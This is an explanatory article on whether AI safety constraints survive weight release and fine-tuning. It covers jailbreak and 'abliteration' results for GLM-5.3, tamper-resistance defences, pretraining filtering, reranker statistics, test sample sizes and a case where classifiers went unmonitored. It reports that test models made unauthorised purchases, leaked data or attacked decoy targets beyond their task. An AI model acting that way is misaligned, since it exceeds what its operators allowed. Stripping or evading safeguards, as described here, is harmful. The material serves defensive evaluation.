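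Z.ai followed it with GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested the model at Anthropic, a competitor, for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers also note that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who defend computer systems.

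OpenAI's reassuring findings about gpt-oss can't be applied to a model like GLM-5.3. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions.

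Many people now download models that someone else has already altered. Stokel-Walker's November 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer reports that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. One of the tags is "abliterated", which means that the part of the network that produces refusals has been altered to disable them. The count depends on how uploaders label their models, can include several versions of the same original, and doesn't measure how many people use them. One uploader says that an altered GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

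Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems, but a model that doesn't refuse requests may have other uses. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Similar models stayed up, and the company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a news report in Chinese, describes a startup that sells a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, although the product still does not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to the report, a voluntary US scheme for checking new models before release does not cover open models.

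### Training models to resist tampering

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen customers' data, mix in safety examples or repair a model afterwards. A developer that publishes weights has to build in any resistance beforehand. One method, Booster, tries to make harmful training less effective by minimising

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\big[h(\theta) - h(\theta - \alpha g)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $h$ is the loss on harmful examples, which is low when the model readily writes them. Since $g$ is the direction that raises $h$ fastest, subtracting $\alpha g$ from the weights imitates a harmful fine-tuning step of length $\alpha$. The bracketed term is therefore the progress an attacker would make in one step, though a real attacker can take hundreds. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes that progress.

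TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. Other methods, such as circuit breakers, disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful text.

Hossain and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with five such methods and released by the methods' inventors. Circuit breakers and two other methods did little to reduce harmfulness after tampering. The remaining two, CRL (a relative of circuit breakers) and TAR, had some effect and appear in the table.

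| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst harmfulness score after tampering | MMLU-Pro accuracy before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 18% |

CRL helped against accidental damage, lowering the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But it had already lost much of its general ability before the tampering began. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised its accuracy only to 24%, still far below the original model's. A model that answers ordinary questions badly may also give less useful answers to harmful ones, which would lower its harmfulness score without making it more likely to refuse.

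The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, using the settings from the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The results for one defence, Booster, show why a single test can mislead. In an initial check on Llama-2-7B, Booster cut the score after one fine-tuning attack from 0.18 to 0.03. But against the full search, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B each had an average score with Booster within 0.04 of their score without it.

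Defences did better against a weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. With its settings tuned for this attack, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the base version of Llama-3-8B's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence might help a fine-tuning service that limits how long customers can train and screens out most harmful data. It offers little to a developer who publishes weights, because the same defences left scores of at least 0.82 after the stronger attack.

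Earlier tests of TAR had also been discouraging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their experiments in *Deep Ignorance* partly because two previous evaluations had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers find that the best defences last for several hundred. The TamperBench team is independent of TAR's inventors, but it includes inventors of two other methods it tested, CRL and latent adversarial training (one of the methods that made little difference), so it had no obvious motive to report poor results for those two.

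### Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals to get at it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge by removing documents about certain biology topics from the pretraining data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data.

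The filter first searched for keywords from a list, and about 8% of the pretraining documents contained enough of them to be flagged. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In other versions, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in some or all of the data, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

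The models trained on filtered data did poorly on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but safe to publish, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods such as circuit breakers could withstand.

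A filtered model could still use dangerous information placed in its prompt, for instance by a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defenses the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents to read. The models were also small and had no chat training, and multiple-choice accuracy is only a rough proxy for being able to help with a weapon.

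Filtering suits harms that depend on specialist knowledge. It would do little to stop a model from writing threats, which requires only ordinary language skills. Even specialist knowledge may be recoverable after filtering, as it was in Li and colleagues' artificial world of drugs.

TamperBench did not test filtered models, so its results neither confirm nor undermine those of O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss involved a much milder filter, which roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's pretraining. The researchers found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing the material almost completely.

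## How to test whether a constraint survives

A developer can test how much of a constraint would survive by measuring the harm rate of the original weights and of a fine-tuned copy, each with the reranker on and off. The table uses the policy from the running example and a perfect scorer choosing among four drafts. It assumes that after fine-tuning, 95% of the policy's drafts are harmful.

| | Reranker on | Reranker off |
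|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.16% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 81% | 95% |

The top-left figure is the harm rate with the reranker running and the weights unmodified. The top-right figure applies to people who download the weights and run them unmodified, and to requests that bypass the reranker. The bottom-left figure matters to a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model but still reranks its outputs. The bottom-right figure is the harm rate when someone fine-tunes the weights and runs them without the reranker.

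A safety score for the complete system covers only the top-left condition, so it can't support a decision to release the weights. In the earlier comparison, best-of-4 and reinforcement learning had nearly equal harm rates until the reward model was removed.

A full-system test can measure a different model from the one it is meant to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the safety tests of a model sold in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable's classifiers flag. The classifiers flagged requests throughout the cybersecurity tests, so Fable's performance was nearly identical to the older model's. Anthropic therefore reported cybersecurity results for Mythos with the safeguards off.

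The bottom row needs more than one experiment, because harmless and malicious fine-tuning do different amounts of damage and the result depends on the training settings, as TamperBench found. A company that screens customers' training data can focus on attacks that would get past the screening, but a developer about to publish weights has to try the strongest attacks it can.

### A reranker over a damaged policy

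The 81% in the table is $0.95^4$, the chance that all four drafts are harmful, in which case even a perfect scorer has to return a harmful one. With 16 drafts the harm rate is still 44%, and getting it below 1% takes 90 drafts.

The scorer that errs 5% of the time does worse. Its harm rate is 83% with four drafts and never falls below 50%, because the damaged policy produces so few safe drafts that the scorer mistakenly passes as many harmful ones.

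An output filter doesn't have this limit, because it can refuse. The next table compares perfect rerankers with a filter that has a 5% error rate and checks a single draft.

| Harmful drafts | Harm rate, best-of-4 | Harm rate, best-of-16 | Requests that get a harmful answer, filter | Requests that get no answer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | almost 0 | 1.0% | 23% |
| 50% | 6.3% | almost 0 | 2.5% | 50% |
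| 95% | 81% | 44% | 4.8% | 91% |

With the badly damaged policy, the imperfect filter lets through far fewer harmful answers than either perfect reranker. Half of the answers that reach users are harmful, but the filter blocks nine requests in ten, which operators should notice quickly.

These figures depend on the scorer detecting the damaged policy's harmful answers as well as it detected the original policy's. Fine-tuning may change how the policy words those answers, so developers need to measure the bottom-left condition rather than calculate it from the others.

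### Using both arrangements

A developer that uses both safety training and an external reranker or filter keeps some protection if a serving error or an API bypass removes the reranker, or if fine-tuning through the company's service damages the safety training. A weight release can defeat both, since recipients can leave out the reranker or filter and then fine-tune the policy.

Sparrow combined safety training with reranking, while commercial systems more often combine safety training with filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse.

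A system can also filter the drafts, rerank those that pass and refuse if none does. When an application asks for several answers in one request on Azure, Microsoft marks each filtered answer separately, so the application could rerank the rest. But each extra draft gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If the damaged policy writes four drafts instead of one, and the system chooses at random among those that pass the imperfect filter, the share of requests that get a harmful answer rises from 4.8% to 16%.

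Using best-of-4 with filters requires four times as much generation and blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to keep blocking some benign work because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company also retrained a classifier after an earlier launch to block fewer harmless biology questions.

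A more serious objection is that the two layers may fail in the same cases. For example, a reranker adds little if it reuses the reward model used to train the policy.

Developers can test for this overlap by collecting harmful answers from the policy before and after safety training and comparing the share of each set that the scorer passes. If the share rises sharply after training, as it does in the running example, the developer needs a second scorer trained on different data.

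### Keeping the comparison fair

All four conditions need the same prompts, judge, sampling settings and chat template. The judge shouldn't be the reward model used for reranking, because its errors would then go undetected.

The system prompt also has to stay the same. In Anthropic's tests of single requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one used on claude.ai, so harmful responses were about eleven times as common without it. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without the prompt and 94% of the time with it. A developer who tested the reranked system with a system prompt and the bare policy without one could wrongly attribute the whole difference to removing the reranker.

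The fine-tuned copy also needs a capability check, such as TamperBench's 10% limit on lost accuracy. Hossain and colleagues applied that limit to 560 MMLU-Pro questions. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests, including coding and mathematics, also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. One test can therefore replace several, though not perfectly.

For a model that starts at 45% accuracy, a 10% relative fall is 4.5 percentage points. Random error on 560 questions is about 4 points either way, so a model near the limit could pass or fail by chance. Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

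### How many answers to test

Safe systems fail so rarely that a test may find no failures at all. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all safe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system produces no failures in 3,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, compared with 3% for 100 answers. Conditions with high harm rates need fewer answers, and 100 are enough to estimate a rate of 20% to within about 8 percentage points. Distinguishing a rate of 0.16% from one of 0.32% reliably would take about 15,000 answers from each system.

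The formula assumes independent trials and a perfect judge. If testers draw ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and each prompt tends to produce either all safe or all harmful answers, the 3,000 answers provide little more information than 300 independent trials would, so the upper bound is closer to 1%. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, a bound of 0.1% rises to 0.125%.

The industry group MLCommons runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, whose top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses break its rules (MLCommons, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*). The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). With one answer per prompt, a system with 11 violations would get the top grade, but the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be below 0.1% only if it had six or fewer.

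A statistical bound covers only prompts like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard hacking exercises in which researchers planted decoy targets outside the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

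People who have the weights can also keep trying to jailbreak the model. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests accounts for this by passing the model only if it resists all of a set number of attempts.

### Monitoring after launch

Operators need to know whether the scorer ran on each answer. The software that delivers answers should record each answer's route, its scores and whether it was an unscored draft, because the scorer can't record answers that bypass it.

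The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts.

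Anthropic used another model to scan every message the contractors had sent, and staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other such gaps were now more likely. Independently counting the answers generated and the answers screened would probably have exposed the problem much sooner. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) suggests there is a good chance that people who say they got around the classifiers found a route that had no classifiers, rather than a jailbreak.

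A simple way to check a live reranker is to send it a known safe draft and a known harmful one every few minutes, and to raise an alarm if it ranks the harmful one higher. Operators should do this on every route, including internal ones.

They should also break the scorer in a test environment by switching it off, delaying it past its time limit or making it give every draft the same score. For each fault, they should record what the user receives and how long an alarm takes to go off. On Azure, such a test would also show whether the application detects the error object that accompanies an unfiltered answer.

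### What developers report

Recent system cards, in which developers report a model's safety tests, include results for models without their external safeguards. OpenAI ran its main tests of GPT-6 Astra's responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. It says its jailbreak results cover only one layer of protection.

In one set of tests, OpenAI measured how models behaved with and without an external confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The models worked in simulated offices where they could make unauthorised purchases or leak data.

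| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | Misaligned outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the instructions, Sol's rate more than doubles, while Astra's hardly changes. Astra's caution therefore seems to come mostly from its weights. Developers could report the effect of removing a reranker in the same way, although instructions are not a reranker.

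Anthropic's card also gives harmlessness results without the additional safeguards used in production. It separately reports how many harmful cybersecurity examples the classifiers catch. Because the two tests use different examples, readers can't combine them into a harm rate for the full system. For some risks, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. This version is closest to the fine-tuned condition, although it comes from Anthropic's own training rather than an attack on the finished model.

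Anthropic was already testing safeguards separately in 2025, when it published a report on its classifiers that covered both automated tests and people's attempts to defeat them. MLCommons grades "bare models" and "AI systems" separately and advises readers to use the grade that matches their own configuration. It grades Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation "Very Good" but lists no grade for the model alone, so readers can't tell how much the moderation contributed.

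For open-weight models, the fine-tuned condition is the more common omission. Hossain and colleagues note that developers and researchers often test safety only on the original model, which can make its safeguards look more durable than they are. OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss in August 2025 are an exception, and *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the results contributed to the company's decision to release the model.
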